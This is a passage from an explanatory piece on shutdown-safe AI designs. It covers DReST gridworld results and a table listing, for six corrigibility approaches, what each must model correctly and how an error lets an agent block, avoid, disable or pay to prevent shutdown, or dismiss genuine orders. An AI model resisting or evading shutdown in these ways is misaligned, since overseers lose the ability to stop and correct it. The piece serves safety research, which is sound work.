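The experiments don't establish how much performance is lost. The gridworld agents trained with DReST scored 11 or 17 per cent higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. But this measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose, so an agent that collects one coin out of one scores as well as one that collects 100 out of 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and plan to measure performance without this adjustment. Thorstad adds that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how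 likely agents are to resist shutdown in the first place, which is also disputed.

### What each design must get right

| Design | What must be modelled correctly | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Causal indifference | The stop variable, and the routes by which the agent affects its overseers and its reward | The agent can again gain by blocking a stop |
| Deference from uncertainty | What people may want, how bad a fault would be, and how reliable their orders are | The agent dismisses a genuine order as a slip |
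| External stop | Nothing in the agent for the stop to take effect, but its incentives must not favour evasion | The stop works when triggered, but the agent may avoid or disable it first |
| Holtman's redundant interlocks | Which actions would damage the interlocks, and what counts as a button press | One misprediction may disable several interlocks at once |
| Constrained optimisation | How overseers decide, what shuts everything down, and the human utility function | The agent accepts a policy under which people lose control |
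| Thornley's POST-agents | Which events count as a shutdown | The agent pays to prevent any stop that it classes as an accident |
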